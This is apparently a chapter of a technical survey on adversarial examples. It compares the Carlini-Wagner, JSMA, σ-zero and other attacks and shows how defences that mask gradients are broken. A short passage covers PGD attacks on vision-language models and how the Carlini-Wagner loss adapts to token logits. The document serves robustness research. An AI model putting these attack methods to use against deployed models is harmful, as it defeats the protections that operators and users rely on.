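| Single sign step, L∞ | 0.22 | 0.26 (42%) | – (0%) | 0.015 (99%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.34 (1%) |

The advantage is large under L2 but small under L∞. For the easiest CIFAR-10 target, iterated sign steps did slightly better than the L∞ attack, with a mean distortion of 0.0078 against 0.0092. This contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that the new attacks are never worse than earlier ones. The L∞ attack lowers its threshold by 10% at a time, which can make a result at most about 11% too large and so explains only part of the 18% difference. Rounding may account for some of the rest, since both means are only about two brightness steps.

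On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack always succeeded against Inception v3. Of the 89,401 pixels in an image, it changed an average of 48 for the easiest target class, 410 for a random one and 5,200 for the hardest. They call it the first published L0 attack to make an ImageNet classifier output a chosen class. JSMA scored 0% on ImageNet because its search over pairs of pixels takes too much computation.

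Under L2, Carlini and Wagner's attack needed a distortion of 0.32 for the easiest target, while DeepFool needed 0.91. Under L∞, their attack's mean distortions were 0.004, 0.006 and 0.01 for the easiest, random and hardest targets, or about 1, 1.5 and 2.5 brightness steps. These averages suggest that flipping the lowest bit of each pixel is typically enough only when any wrong label will do, although Carlini and Wagner write that it can produce any desired label.

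Carlini and Wagner also repeated an experiment in which Papernot and colleagues had used JSMA to turn a completely black image into each digit. People could clearly recognise the resulting 0, 2, 3 and 5. When Carlini and Wagner used their own attack, none of the digits was recognisable. JSMA had evidently drawn more of the digit than was necessary for the network to classify the image as that digit.

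### The terms of the comparison

Carlini and Wagner ran both attacks in this comparison, including the one they invented. They wrote their own versions of DeepFool and the gradient sign methods, but for the saliency map attack (JSMA) they used the public CleverHans code, which they made 50 times faster without affecting its accuracy.

The comparison's rules favoured attacks that minimise the perturbation. An attack succeeded if it produced the target class, however large the change, and attacks were then ranked by mean distortion. Papernot and colleagues had designed JSMA to stay under a cap of 112 changed pixels on MNIST. For the hardest target, its logit version changed 180 on average, so many of those successes would have counted as failures under that cap. The single sign step was designed to be fast, not to minimise the perturbation. DeepFool made one untargeted attempt per image, while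 the Carlini-Wagner figure is the best of nine targeted attempts.

There was also no limit on computation. Carlini and Wagner estimate that their L0 attack was 2 to 10 times slower than their optimised JSMA, and that their other attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones. They gave no exact times because they had parallelised only some of the attacks, which would have made the comparison unfair. No attack took more than a few minutes per image.

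These terms probably exaggerate the differences, but they are unlikely to explain why JSMA changed three to eight times as many inputs. The best evidence for the ranking is that researchers who set out to improve JSMA still found that the Carlini-Wagner attack changed fewer inputs.

### Weighted and Taylor saliency maps

Combey and colleagues kept JSMA's greedy search and changed its score. They start from the derivative of the log-probability of the target class:

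∂ log Fₜ / ∂xᵢ = (1 − Fₜ) · Jₜᵢ − Σ Fₖ · Jₖᵢ, summed over all k other than t

Here each rival counts in proportion to its probability. Their weighted JSMA therefore keeps α and replaces β with

βᵢ = Σ Fₖ · Jₖᵢ

As before, α must be positive and β negative. With the new β, these conditions guarantee that the target's probability rises, at least for a small change. With the original β they do not, so JSMA can favour a change that raises the source logit more than the target's. The weighted version rejects such a change when the source class dominates the new β.

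Taylor JSMA also accounts for how far each input can still move. Before computing the score, it multiplies both α and β by 1 − xᵢ, the distance to full brightness, so the derivative of a nearly white pixel matters less than that of a black one. The Carlini-Wagner L0 attack ranks pixels similarly, but it multiplies the derivative by the change it has already made to each pixel.

Neither version removes the product. On the small model, the weighted score is about 8 for the pair of inputs 1 and 4 and about 7 for inputs 1 and 2, so the attack still chooses the wrong pair and fails. Taylor JSMA gives the same result because all inputs start at 0. The derivative of the log-probability is a sum that would have ranked inputs 1 and 2 first, but Combey and colleagues turned it back into a product.

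The new scores still work better on real images. Combey and colleagues tried to turn every correctly classified image into each of the other nine classes, with at most 56 steps per attempt. The table gives the results for test images, and the means cover successful attempts only.

| | Success rate, MNIST | Mean inputs changed, MNIST | Success rate, CIFAR-10 | Mean inputs changed, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
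| JSMA | 87.3% | 44.6 | 84.9% | 46.1 |
| Weighted JSMA | 97.0% | 38.1 | 95.0% | 38.8 |
| Taylor JSMA | 98.7% | 35.5 | 97.0% | 37.5 |

The means understate the improvement, because the new attacks also succeed on harder images on which the original one fails. JSMA's success rate was about 10 percentage points below the 97% that Papernot and colleagues reported. Combey and colleagues attribute this to their more accurate network. On a second, slightly less accurate network, JSMA succeeded in 96.7% of attempts. Its success rate can evidently vary a lot between networks with almost the same accuracy.

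Taylor JSMA's extra multiplications take almost no time, and it needs fewer steps than JSMA. On 1,000 MNIST images, it was 1.41 times as fast as JSMA when each attack ran on one image at a time. In batches of 1,000 the difference disappeared, because a batch finishes only when its slowest image does.

The Carlini-Wagner L0 attack was so slow that the comparison used only 100 CIFAR-10 images. It succeeded in 99.89% of attempts and changed 25 inputs on average, about a third fewer than Taylor JSMA on the full test set. It took about an hour and a half to make nine adversarial examples from one image. The new attacks took 100 seconds, making them at least 54 times faster. This ratio depends heavily on the code. Combey and colleagues write that Carlini and Wagner reported a factor of 20, but the original paper gives 2 to 10.

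The gap was smaller in non-targeted attacks on GTSRB, a collection of traffic-sign photographs in 43 classes. The attacks ran on 1,000 test images and could change at most 3.7% of the inputs.

| | Success rate | Mean inputs changed | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-targeted JSMA | 91.4% | 20.7 | 3,604 |
| Non-targeted Taylor JSMA | 96.9% | 15.9 | 660 |
| Maximal JSMA | 98.4% | 19.0 | 7,470 |
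| Maximal weighted JSMA | 99.4% | 15.5 | 6,302 |
| Carlini-Wagner L0 | 97.8% | 13.6 | 260,751 |

Taylor JSMA changed about two more inputs than the Carlini-Wagner attack but took 11 minutes instead of three days. For someone who has to test a small classifier repeatedly, the time saved is worth the extra changes. The new attacks do not help with large images because they still search over pairs of pixels, and Combey and colleagues recommend them only for small inputs.

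### How AttackBench scores an attack

For AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks on the same five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks, most of them defended. They allowed each at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image and counted any wrong label as a success.

The benchmark's optimality score compares each attack with the best result that any attack achieved on the same image. Cinà and colleagues define it through areas under the curves of accuracy against perturbation size. For the correctly classified images x, this is the same as

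score = Σ max(ε₀ − dₓ, 0) / Σ (ε₀ − dₓ*)

where dₓ is the size of the attack's perturbation, dₓ* is the smallest size that any attack found for that image, and ε₀ is the largest of the dₓ*. An attack that always matches the best known result scores 100%. The final score is the average over all networks.

An attack can score high even if its perturbations are much larger than the smallest known. Suppose the smallest known sizes for three images are 1, 2 and 5, and an attack uses perturbations twice as large. Its score is (3 + 1 + 0) / (4 + 3 + 0), or 57%. If the smallest known size for the third image is 20 instead of 5, and the attack still uses twice the smallest size for each image, it scores 92%. One very resistant image can make all attacks look good, so the ranking is more informative than the percentages.

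σ-zero came first under L0, with 98.4% on CIFAR-10 and 99.8% on ImageNet. The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) was second with 85.3% and 87.5%. Under L2, the decoupled direction and norm attack (DDN) led with 92.9% and 98.6%, although Auto-PGD equalled its score on CIFAR-10. The targeted form of Auto-PGD led under L∞ on both datasets.

Cinà and Rony, who share first authorship of AttackBench, also led the work on two of the winning attacks, σ-zero and DDN respectively. The benchmark reduces the scope for favouritism by counting passes automatically and leaving the attacks' code unchanged, but the researchers still chose the networks and the limit on passes.

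### Where the Carlini-Wagner attack ranks

The L∞ version was among the five lowest-ranked attacks on CIFAR-10, with a score of 62.5%. One library's implementation scored 94.9% on one adversarially trained network but 0.6% on another. It succeeded on every image in both cases, so it must have found only very large perturbations on the second network. Another library's implementation scored 61.7% on that network.

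The L2 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack did better. Cinà and colleagues list separate scores for 42 implementations of L2 attacks on each CIFAR-10 network. Averaged over the five networks, the best of the five Carlini-Wagner implementations scores 81.8%, which ranks 15th, or ninth if only the best implementation of each attack is counted. The other four Carlini-Wagner implementations score from 64.8% to 78.6%.

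Most of the shortfall comes from defended networks. On the undefended network, the best Carlini-Wagner version scored 96.0% and the best attack 98.9%. On a network with a certified defence, which mathematically guarantees robustness to small perturbations, they scored 60.3% and 88.7%.

AttackBench's limit of 2,000 passes puts the Carlini-Wagner attack at a particular disadvantage, because the attack must also search for the constant c. The 1,000 steps that usually suffice for one value of c had to cover every value. Carlini and Wagner's own comparison of loss functions had allowed up to 400,000 passes per attack, 200 times as many. The AttackBench result fairly measures what the attack achieves with a given amount of computation, but not what it could find with more.

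One library's version computed the gradients of the two logits in separate backward passes, although one pass would have been enough. It used about 1,500 backward passes for fewer than 500 forward passes.

The optimiser's design may also matter. Nearly all the top attacks rescale or project the gradient, so its length does not determine the step length, and most shrink their steps over time. The top attacks only occasionally use Adam, the optimiser that Carlini and Wagner chose.

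AttackBench does not show how JSMA compares with the Carlini-Wagner L0 attack. Its list of attacks includes JSMA, but neither attack is among the six L0 implementations for which Cinà and colleagues report results.

### σ-zero and the smooth count

σ-zero combines the Carlini-Wagner loss with the smooth count of changed inputs described earlier, in which each input adds δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ). The formula in *σ-zero* comes from writing the number of changed inputs as the sum of sign(δᵢ)² and replacing the sign with δᵢ / √(δᵢ² + σ).

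With σ = 0.001, the value used in the experiments, a change of 0.5 adds 0.996 to the count and a change of 0.01 adds 0.09. The derivative, 2σδ / (δ² + σ)², is largest for changes of about 0.02 and more than a thousand times smaller for a change of 0.5. Gradient descent on the count therefore pushes small changes back to zero and leaves large ones almost unchanged, whereas the distance term in an L2 attack reduces the largest changes most strongly.

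The attack minimises

max(Z_y − largest other logit, 0) + [1 if the label is still correct] + (smooth count) / n

where y is the correct class and n the number of inputs. The first term is the untargeted form of the Carlini-Wagner loss, and its gradient is again a difference of two Jacobian rows. There is no constant c to search for. The last term never exceeds 1, so any image that fools the network has a lower objective than any image that does not.

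Starting from δ = 0, each iteration does the following:

1. Compute the gradient of the objective and rescale it so that its largest entry is 1 or −1.
2. Take a step against the gradient and clip the image to the valid range.
3. Set every change smaller than a threshold τ to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3.
4. Raise τ slightly if the image fools the network, and lower it slightly if it doesn't.
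5. Record the perturbation if it fools the network with fewer changed inputs than any before.

The steps and the adjustments to τ both shrink over time. While the label is correct, the logit difference usually dominates the gradient. Once the label has changed, that term is zero, so the gradient comes only from the count. This gradient is tiny, but the rescaling in step 1 turns it into a full-size step. The attack therefore alternates between fooling the network and removing changes.

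Thresholding is essential to σ-zero because, with the smooth count alone, the attack changed every input by a small amount. Unlike JSMA and the Carlini-Wagner L0 attack, σ-zero can change an input again after dropping it, because its threshold τ never freezes an input permanently.

σ-zero changed a median of 16 inputs on one adversarially trained MNIST network and 9 on another, compared with 29 and 24 for FMN. On an undefended ImageNet network, σ-zero changed a median of 5 inputs and FMN changed 12. The Brendel-Bethge attack, which starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and follows the decision boundary towards the original, had the next lowest median there, at 7 inputs. It took 232 seconds per image, compared with 1.2 seconds for σ-zero.

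On several CIFAR-10 networks, SparseFool changed a median of about 3,070 of the 3,072 inputs, although it had originally been reported to change only about 1% of the pixels on CIFAR-10. The networks were different, but so large a gap suggests a problem with the code or its settings, which casts some doubt on how well the rival attacks were set up. As in AttackBench, the comparison included neither JSMA nor the Carlini-Wagner L0 attack.

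### Present use

The Carlini-Wagner loss has remained in wider use than the attack itself. According to Cinà and colleagues, most current attacks use the cross-entropy loss, the difference of logits that Carlini and Wagner introduced, or the logit ratio from AutoAttack. They conclude that researchers should test new defences against attacks other than the usual ones. Some researchers, including Takahashi and colleagues, still use the original L2 attack as an additional check. If it is used alone and with few steps, it can make a defended network look more robust than it is.

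JSMA is now mainly useful for inputs with few features, such as network records, where the pair search is fast and each change takes effort to make. For large images, σ-zero is a better choice for an attacker who wants to change few pixel values.

Recent work has also applied gradient attacks to vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) tested two such models with public weights, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision. It used untargeted PGD to change only the images, then measured the models' accuracy on a standard question set, VQA v2. Both models became less accurate. Llama 3.2 Vision was less accurate to begin with but lost less under attack, especially when the perturbations were large. Its lower starting point may explain part of that difference. The study used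 only PGD, so a stronger attack could change which model loses less accuracy.

JSMA would be hard to use on models like these. A language model computes a logit for every token (a word or part of a word) in a vocabulary of tens of thousands or more, and β would weight them all equally. The images are also too large for a search over pairs. The Carlini-Wagner loss is easier to adapt because, at each position in the text, it uses only the logits of the target token and the highest-scoring other token. This is similar to the gap loss that Carlini and Wagner applied to each frame of a speech recording.

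## Defences that hide the gradient

Almost every attack described so far relies on derivatives. A network can therefore appear robust because its derivatives are useless to an attacker, even though adversarial examples remain just as close to its inputs. This is called gradient masking. A truly robust network has no adversarial examples close to its inputs. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree, since a gradient can be slightly or completely misleading.

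Multiplying every logit of the small four-input model by 100 masks its gradient. The logits become 800, 100 and 0. Rescaling does not move the boundary, so the smallest L2 perturbation that reaches it is still (1, 0.6, 0, 0.2). But the target's probability is now about 10⁻³⁰⁴. A computer using 32-bit numbers rounds this to zero, along with the derivatives of all the probabilities, so an attack that differentiates probabilities cannot take its first step.

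### Defensive distillation

Papernot and colleagues proposed defensive distillation as a general way to protect a classifier. It has four steps:

1. Train a network with a softmax that first divides the logits by a constant T, called the temperature.
2. Run this network on the training images, still at temperature T, and record its probabilities. These "soft labels" might describe an image as 80% a 7 and 20% a 1.
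3. Train a second network of the same design on the soft labels, again at temperature T.
4. Use the second network at temperature 1.

Soft labels were meant to keep the second network from overfitting its training data and so remove the blind spots where adversarial examples were thought to lie.

During training the softmax receives Z/T, so the network learns logits about T times as large as usual, and in step 4 they are no longer divided by T. Carlini and Wagner added up the absolute values of the ten logits and found an average total of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100.

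### Why the older attacks failed

With logits this large, the softmax gives the chosen class a probability of almost exactly 1, and the other probabilities and all the derivatives usually round to zero. Papernot and colleagues had tested their defence with JSMA-F, the version of the saliency map attack that differentiates probabilities. Its saliency map is then all zeros, so the attack finds no pair of pixels to change.

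Carlini and Wagner give the same reason for the failure of DeepFool and the L-BFGS attack. They could fix the L-BFGS attack by using the logit gap as its loss, or by dividing the logits by T before the softmax. The same division did not fix the fast gradient sign method, and they could not explain why.

JSMA-Z differentiates the logits, so it avoids the rounding problem, but it still fails. Carlini and Wagner attribute this to the equal weight it gives every class, however unlikely, and argue that distillation magnifies this flaw by enlarging the logits. That explanation is incomplete, because multiplying every logit by 100 also multiplies every α and β by 100, which changes neither their signs nor the ranking of the pairs. Distillation must also change how the derivatives of different classes compare.

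Rounding can defeat an attack even when nobody has tried to defend the network. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained classifiers to decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot paper. For one image, a ResNet-20 network produced logits of 49.2 for "mark" and −48.6 for "no mark". The probability of "no mark", about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, rounded to 0 and the probability of "mark" rounded to 1, so the gradient of the cross-entropy was exactly zero. In a ResNet-20 trained only on clearly filled or empty bubbles, this happened at the first step for all 1,000 test images.

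Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss left that network's accuracy at 100% even when the attack could change every pixel by the full brightness range, so it was clearly broken. When Mahmood and colleagues switched to the difference between the two logits, which is essentially the Carlini-Wagner loss, accuracy fell to 0%.

### The Carlini-Wagner attacks on distilled networks

The Carlini-Wagner attack computes the logit gap before the softmax, and its search for c compensates for the change of scale. When the small model's logits are multiplied by 100, the L2 attack finds the same perturbation as before, with c = 0.004 instead of 0.4.

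Carlini and Wagner distilled their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks at T = 100, the temperature that had worked best in the original tests. All three of their attacks succeeded on every image. The table gives the mean distortion for a random target class.

| | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
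| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that defensive distillation adds almost no robustness. This is fair for MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 distillation raised the L2 and L∞ distortions needed to fool the network by about 80%. The L2 distortion was still only 0.60, a root mean square change of under three brightness steps per colour value, which is very hard to see.

The temperature experiment is stronger evidence of masking. On MNIST, Papernot and colleagues found that the success rate of their attack fell from 91% at temperature T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. Carlini and Wagner saw the same decline when they ran JSMA on networks trained at temperatures from 1 to 100. But the mean distance to the adversarial examples found by their L2 attack was almost uncorrelated with temperature (−0.05). Raising the temperature made JSMA fail more often without moving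 the adversarial examples further from the original inputs.

### Transfer from an ordinary network

An attacker can also avoid using the distilled network's derivatives. Carlini and Wagner ran their L2 attack on an ordinary MNIST network and tested the resulting images on a distilled one. With the confidence parameter κ set to 40, almost all the images fooled the distilled network too.

Gradient masking cannot block this attack, because the attack does not use the defended network's gradients. It shows that the distilled network shares the ordinary network's weaknesses. It is less informative about how far adversarial examples are from the original inputs, because a higher κ also requires a larger perturbation. The direct attack shows that distance. Carlini and Wagner recommend that anyone who proposes a defence run both tests.

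### Obfuscated gradients

Defences that masked gradients remained common. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed to withstand white-box attacks, and none came with a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, meaning masking that follows from the design of the defence. They distinguish three kinds:

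- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because the defence contains a step that has no useful derivative or is numerically unstable.
- Stochastic gradients change from one run to the next, because the defence makes random choices.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when the defence passes the image through a very long chain of computations.

Rounding the inputs is a simple way to shatter a gradient. Suppose a defence rounds each of the small model's inputs to the nearest tenth. A tiny change to an input then usually has no effect, so the derivatives are zero almost everywhere. The Carlini-Wagner attack fails along with the other gradient-based attacks, because its loss is computed from the logits, which usually don't change either.

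To recover the gradient, the attacker can replace the non-differentiable step with a differentiable substitute. Rounding barely changes its input, so the attacker can treat its derivative as 1. The gradient of the small model's gap then points along (5, 3, 0, 1) again. Following it leads to perturbations such as (1, 0.7, 0, 0.2), which rounding leaves intact. This perturbation reduces the gap to −0.3.

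Athalye and colleagues call this method backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). It runs the real defence on the forward pass and uses the substitute only on the backward pass. Using the substitute on both passes worked far less well or not at all, presumably because the attack was then optimising against a different network.

Attackers counter random defences by averaging the gradient over many random draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). One defence switched off neurons at random, and its inventors had tested it with a single gradient step. Averaging ten gradients per step reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% with L∞ perturbations of up to 0.031.

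For long chains of computation, the attacker can use a substitute derivative or search over different variables. The table shows the results for some of the defences at the same budget of 0.031.

| Defence | Data | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encode each pixel as a row of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| The same encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
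| Resize and pad the image at random | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Move the image towards a more probable one | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

The encoded network in the second row did worse under attack than Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, which used no encoding and kept 47% accuracy. The encoded network had trained on perturbations from a weak attack, so it had not learned to resist strong ones.

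Athalye and colleagues completely broke six of the seven defences that masked their gradients and partly broke the seventh. The other two defences were both forms of adversarial training, and the attacks did not overturn the claims made for them.

### Signs that a gradient is masked

Masking often produces results that should be impossible. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so if the black-box attack works better, the white-box attack is not finding what is there. Athalye and colleagues list five such signs:

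- A single gradient step works better than many.
- An attack that does not use the network's gradients works better than one that does.
- The attack fails on some images even with no limit on the perturbation.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.

The encoding in the table above showed the second sign. With adversarial training, it kept 80% accuracy under its inventors' white-box attack but only 67% on adversarial examples transferred from another network.

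Such tests can also provide evidence in a defence's favour. *Keep It Real* (2025) studies defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. One defence did well against attacks that used gradients computed through it, but its accuracy collapsed under black-box attacks and attacks that used substitute gradients. Defences that produced more realistic reconstructions lost only a little accuracy in the same tests. At the largest budget, 16/255, substitute gradients still sometimes worked better than the true gradients against these defences, so a defence may mask its gradient at one perturbation size and not at another.

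Some defences that hide the gradient show no clear sign of it, and Athalye and colleagues warn that their list of signs may be incomplete. Checking for these signs also does not replace an adaptive attack, one designed by someone who knows exactly how the defence works.

### A defence that misled AutoAttack

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found that the defence was masking its gradients. It had seemed convincing because it kept about 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, the standard combination of four attacks, and because strong perturbations of a blank image produced recognisable features of the target class.

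The defence adds random noise to copies of the image at several resolutions and computes logits from several layers of the network. To combine them, it subtracts each layer's highest logit from that layer's logits, then subtracts each class's highest resulting value from that class's values, and outputs the third-highest remaining value for each class. The output logits are therefore a poor guide for an attack, whatever loss it uses.

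Zhang and colleagues replaced this rule with a plain average, attacked the modified network, and tested the resulting images on the real defence. The table shows accuracy on 100 test images, with changes of at most 8/255, as they added techniques one at a time.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with many steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, made on the network with plain averaging | 32.6% | 22.2% |
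| With gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With more steps, more draws and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

None of these techniques was new, and an existing test would also have exposed the problem. The test retrains the network's last layer so that every input is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then checks whether an attack finds it. The attack from the defence's original evaluation succeeded in only 60% of cases.

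An earlier version of the evaluators' report mistakenly included perturbations up to ten times larger than the defence allowed, because each stage of the attack measured its budget from the end of the previous stage. The defence's inventor, Stanislav Fort, discovered the error. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the finished images and checking them with a separate program.

*A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports strong gradient masking in fully differentiable networks. When the defence chose at random among several such networks, it withstood standard PGD, but AutoAttack was very effective against it. No single attack, including Carlini-Wagner, can therefore certify a defence. Athalye and colleagues advise running many attacks and counting the attacker's best result for each image.

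### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

Recent papers on defences still report disrupted gradients as a benefit. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning. During training, the network picks a class for each image, at random half the time, and receives a reward of 1 if the class is correct. The training algorithm then adjusts the network's weights to make rewarded choices more likely. Training a six-layer network on CIFAR-10 took about 300 minutes instead of 20.

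Under L2 PGD with ε = 7, this network kept 55.8% accuracy, compared with 5.0% for the same network trained in the ordinary way. But an L2 size of 7 is very large for such small images, equal to a root mean square change of about 32 brightness steps per value. Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack had needed only 0.33 for a random target on their CIFAR-10 network. Accuracy also fell only from 75.0% to 55.8% as ε rose from 0.25 to 7. Such a slow decline is one of the signs of gradient masking, though Zou and colleagues describe it as graceful degradation.

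They did run the checks that settle the question. The table gives accuracy under each attack, with and without adversarial training.

| Attack | Ordinary | Reinforcement learning | Ordinary, adversarially trained | Reinforcement learning, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 PGD, ε = 7 | 5.0% | 55.8% | 5.0% | 48.6% |
| L∞ PGD, ε = 8/255 | 13.4% | 15.8% | 25.1% | 38.5% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 15.4% | 16.7% | 24.9% | 36.3% |
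| Square Attack, no gradients | 11.6% | 12.0% | 19.6% | 32.4% |
| Examples made on the ordinary network | 5.8% | 8.3% | 9.5% | 30.9% |

Without adversarial training, the advantage disappears under every attack except L2 PGD. Zou and colleagues therefore conclude that reinforcement learning disrupts the search for adversarial examples but does not remove them.

They attribute the disruption to smaller gradients and unstable gradient directions. The smaller gradients are a doubtful explanation, because their L2 attack rescales every step to the same length, however small the gradient is. The unstable directions have better support. In the ordinary network, successive gradients pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.8. In the other network the cosine was about −0.2, so the attack kept partly reversing itself. The steps may have been too long, which would explain why Auto-PGD,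 which shortens its steps, does much better.

The combination with adversarial training is more promising, since its advantage holds against the Square Attack and transferred examples, which don't use the network's gradients. But the adversarial training was weak, with single-step perturbations of at most 3/255. Mądry and colleagues' network, which had a different design, kept 45.8% accuracy under PGD at 8/255. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that an attack tailored to their networks might expose further weaknesses.

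### Filters with conflicting Jacobians

In *DRIFT*, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) place four small filters in front of an ImageNet classifier and use them at random. They train the filters to preserve the classifier's answers while making their Jacobians point in different directions. An attacker who averages over the filters should get conflicting gradients. Guesmi and Shafique distinguish this from masking because the gradients exist and are correct. It could still be masking under the definition used here if adversarial examples remain nearby and the averaged gradient does not lead to them.

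Their tests included averaged gradients, substitute gradients and AutoAttack, with changes of at most 4/255. On ResNet-v2, accuracy was 84.7% without an attack and 53.8% under PGD with averaging. When they also replaced the filters' derivatives with a substitute, accuracy rose to 60.2%, and it also rose on the other three networks they tested. The filters are already differentiable, so the substitute only weakened the attack. The lowest adaptive result for ResNet-v2, 50.1% under AutoAttack with averaging, is therefore a better estimate of its accuracy under attack than the 60.2% they highlight.

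Removing the two training terms that make the gradients disagree left accuracy under non-adaptive PGD almost unchanged, at about 76%. Under adaptive PGD, accuracy fell from 53.8% to 3.7%. Nearly all the resistance to an attacker who knows the defence therefore came from terms that act on gradients and do not directly push the decision boundary away, which is consistent with gradient masking but does not prove it.

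Guesmi and Shafique ran two further checks to rule masking out. They compared the computed derivatives with the actual change in the loss over short distances, and the two agreed closely. They also plotted the loss around an image and found a smooth, almost flat surface. But a correct derivative may not lead to an adversarial example, and the plot extends only about 0.012 from the image along random directions of length 1, whereas changing every value by 4/255 moves the image by about 6. An attack without gradients on the complete system would be more informative. They report results for one such attack, the Square Attack, but only where the attacker did not know about the filters.

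Some defences aim only to mislead attackers who can see a network's scores but not its weights. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes one that shifts the gradient these attackers estimate. It remained effective against averaging and against an attack that learns the defence's pattern. This is probably partly because averaging removes random errors but not a consistent bias, although the paper notes that its evidence does not establish the cause. An attacker who knows the weights can avoid the bias by differentiating the original network directly.

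## Random noise as a control in experiments

An attack may change a network's answer because of the perturbation's direction, or because the network fails under any perturbation of that size. To separate these explanations, the experimenter adds random noise of the same size to the same images and counts how often the answer changes. If the attack fools the network on 90% of images and the noise fools it on 2%, the direction matters, but if the noise fools it on 70%, size accounts for most of the errors. The experimenter also needs the error rate on unaltered images, because some of the errors under noise would have occurred anyway.

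### Matching the size

The control for an L2 attack is Gaussian noise, with one normally distributed number per input value, rescaled to the length of the attack's perturbation. Without rescaling, noise with standard deviation σ has a length of about σ√d, where d is the number of input values. A σ of 0.01 gives a length of 0.28 on an MNIST image but 3.9 on a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph.

For an L∞ attack, the control moves every input value by ε, up or down at random. Experimenters often draw each change uniformly between −ε and ε instead. This noise stays within the same limit, but its L2 norm is about 58% as large. FGSM moves nearly every pixel by the full ε, so random signs are the fairer comparison.

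For an L0 attack, the control sets the same number of randomly chosen pixels to 0 or 1, as Modas and colleagues did for SparseFool. If the attack can only brighten pixels, as in the standard version of JSMA, the control should only brighten them too.

Random noise and an adversarial perturbation that start out the same size can differ in size after pixel values are clipped to the valid range. Most MNIST pixels are black and can't get darker, so clipping cancels the negative signs there, which are about half of the random signs. Experimenters should therefore measure both perturbations after clipping.

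Minimum-norm attacks produce perturbations of different sizes for different images, so the control has to match the size image by image. *How Much Do ℓ₁ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) does this when comparing two versions of an L1 attack, one of which limits the change to any single input value. It measures the L1 size of each successful perturbation from the limited attack, then gives the unlimited attack that size as its budget on the same image. On CIFAR-10, the median largest change was 0.06 with the limit and 0.31 without it. A difference in total size cannot explain this gap, but it could have if the attacks had shared only a nominal budget.

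### Shuffling the attack's own perturbation

Noise with the same length as the attack's perturbation can still differ from it in other ways. An attack may change a few pixels a lot and the rest hardly at all, while Gaussian noise is spread evenly across the image. A stricter control randomly shuffles the perturbation's values among the input components. Before clipping, this preserves the L0, L1, L2 and L∞ sizes, but the changes are no longer matched to the derivatives.

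In the small model with four inputs, the smallest L2 perturbation is (1, 0.6, 0, 0.2), whose entries can be arranged in 24 orders. Only the original order closes the whole gap of 7, and the average reduction over all orders is 4.05. Shuffled perturbations still narrow the gap in this model because increasing an input never widens it. In an image, some derivatives are positive and others negative, so the contributions of a shuffled perturbation mostly cancel.

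McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, used this control on models of the human visual system. Each model uses an image network's internal activations to predict how strongly a brain region responds to a picture. They tested 14 networks with L2 perturbations of size 5, which were too faint for people to notice in a pilot experiment. For one network, perturbing a photograph of a face moved the predicted response of a face-selective region to the extreme end of its range. A shuffled version of the perturbation had little or no effect.

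Shuffling also destroys the spatial pattern of the attack's perturbation. If neighbouring pixels change together in the original, the shuffled version is much grainier and might have little effect on a network for that reason alone. Mirroring or shifting the whole perturbation would keep the pattern and test this possibility.

### One draw and the worst of many

A single random draw estimates a network's robustness to typical noise, while an attack looks for the worst case. In the small model, a point drawn uniformly from the whole box of valid inputs has a 7/90 (about 8%) chance of fooling the classifier. With 50 draws, the chance that at least one succeeds is 98%. The success rate of noise therefore depends on whether the experimenter counts each draw separately or counts a set of draws as a success if any one of them succeeds.

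Fawzi and colleagues define robustness to noise as the largest radius at which at most a chosen fraction of random perturbations change the label.

The control should get as many attempts as the attack. If an attack counts as successful when any of 20 runs succeeds, the control needs 20 draws. McNeal and Ratan Murty attacked each image twice, once to raise the predicted response and once to lower it, and kept the larger change. A matching control would keep the larger effect of two shuffles.

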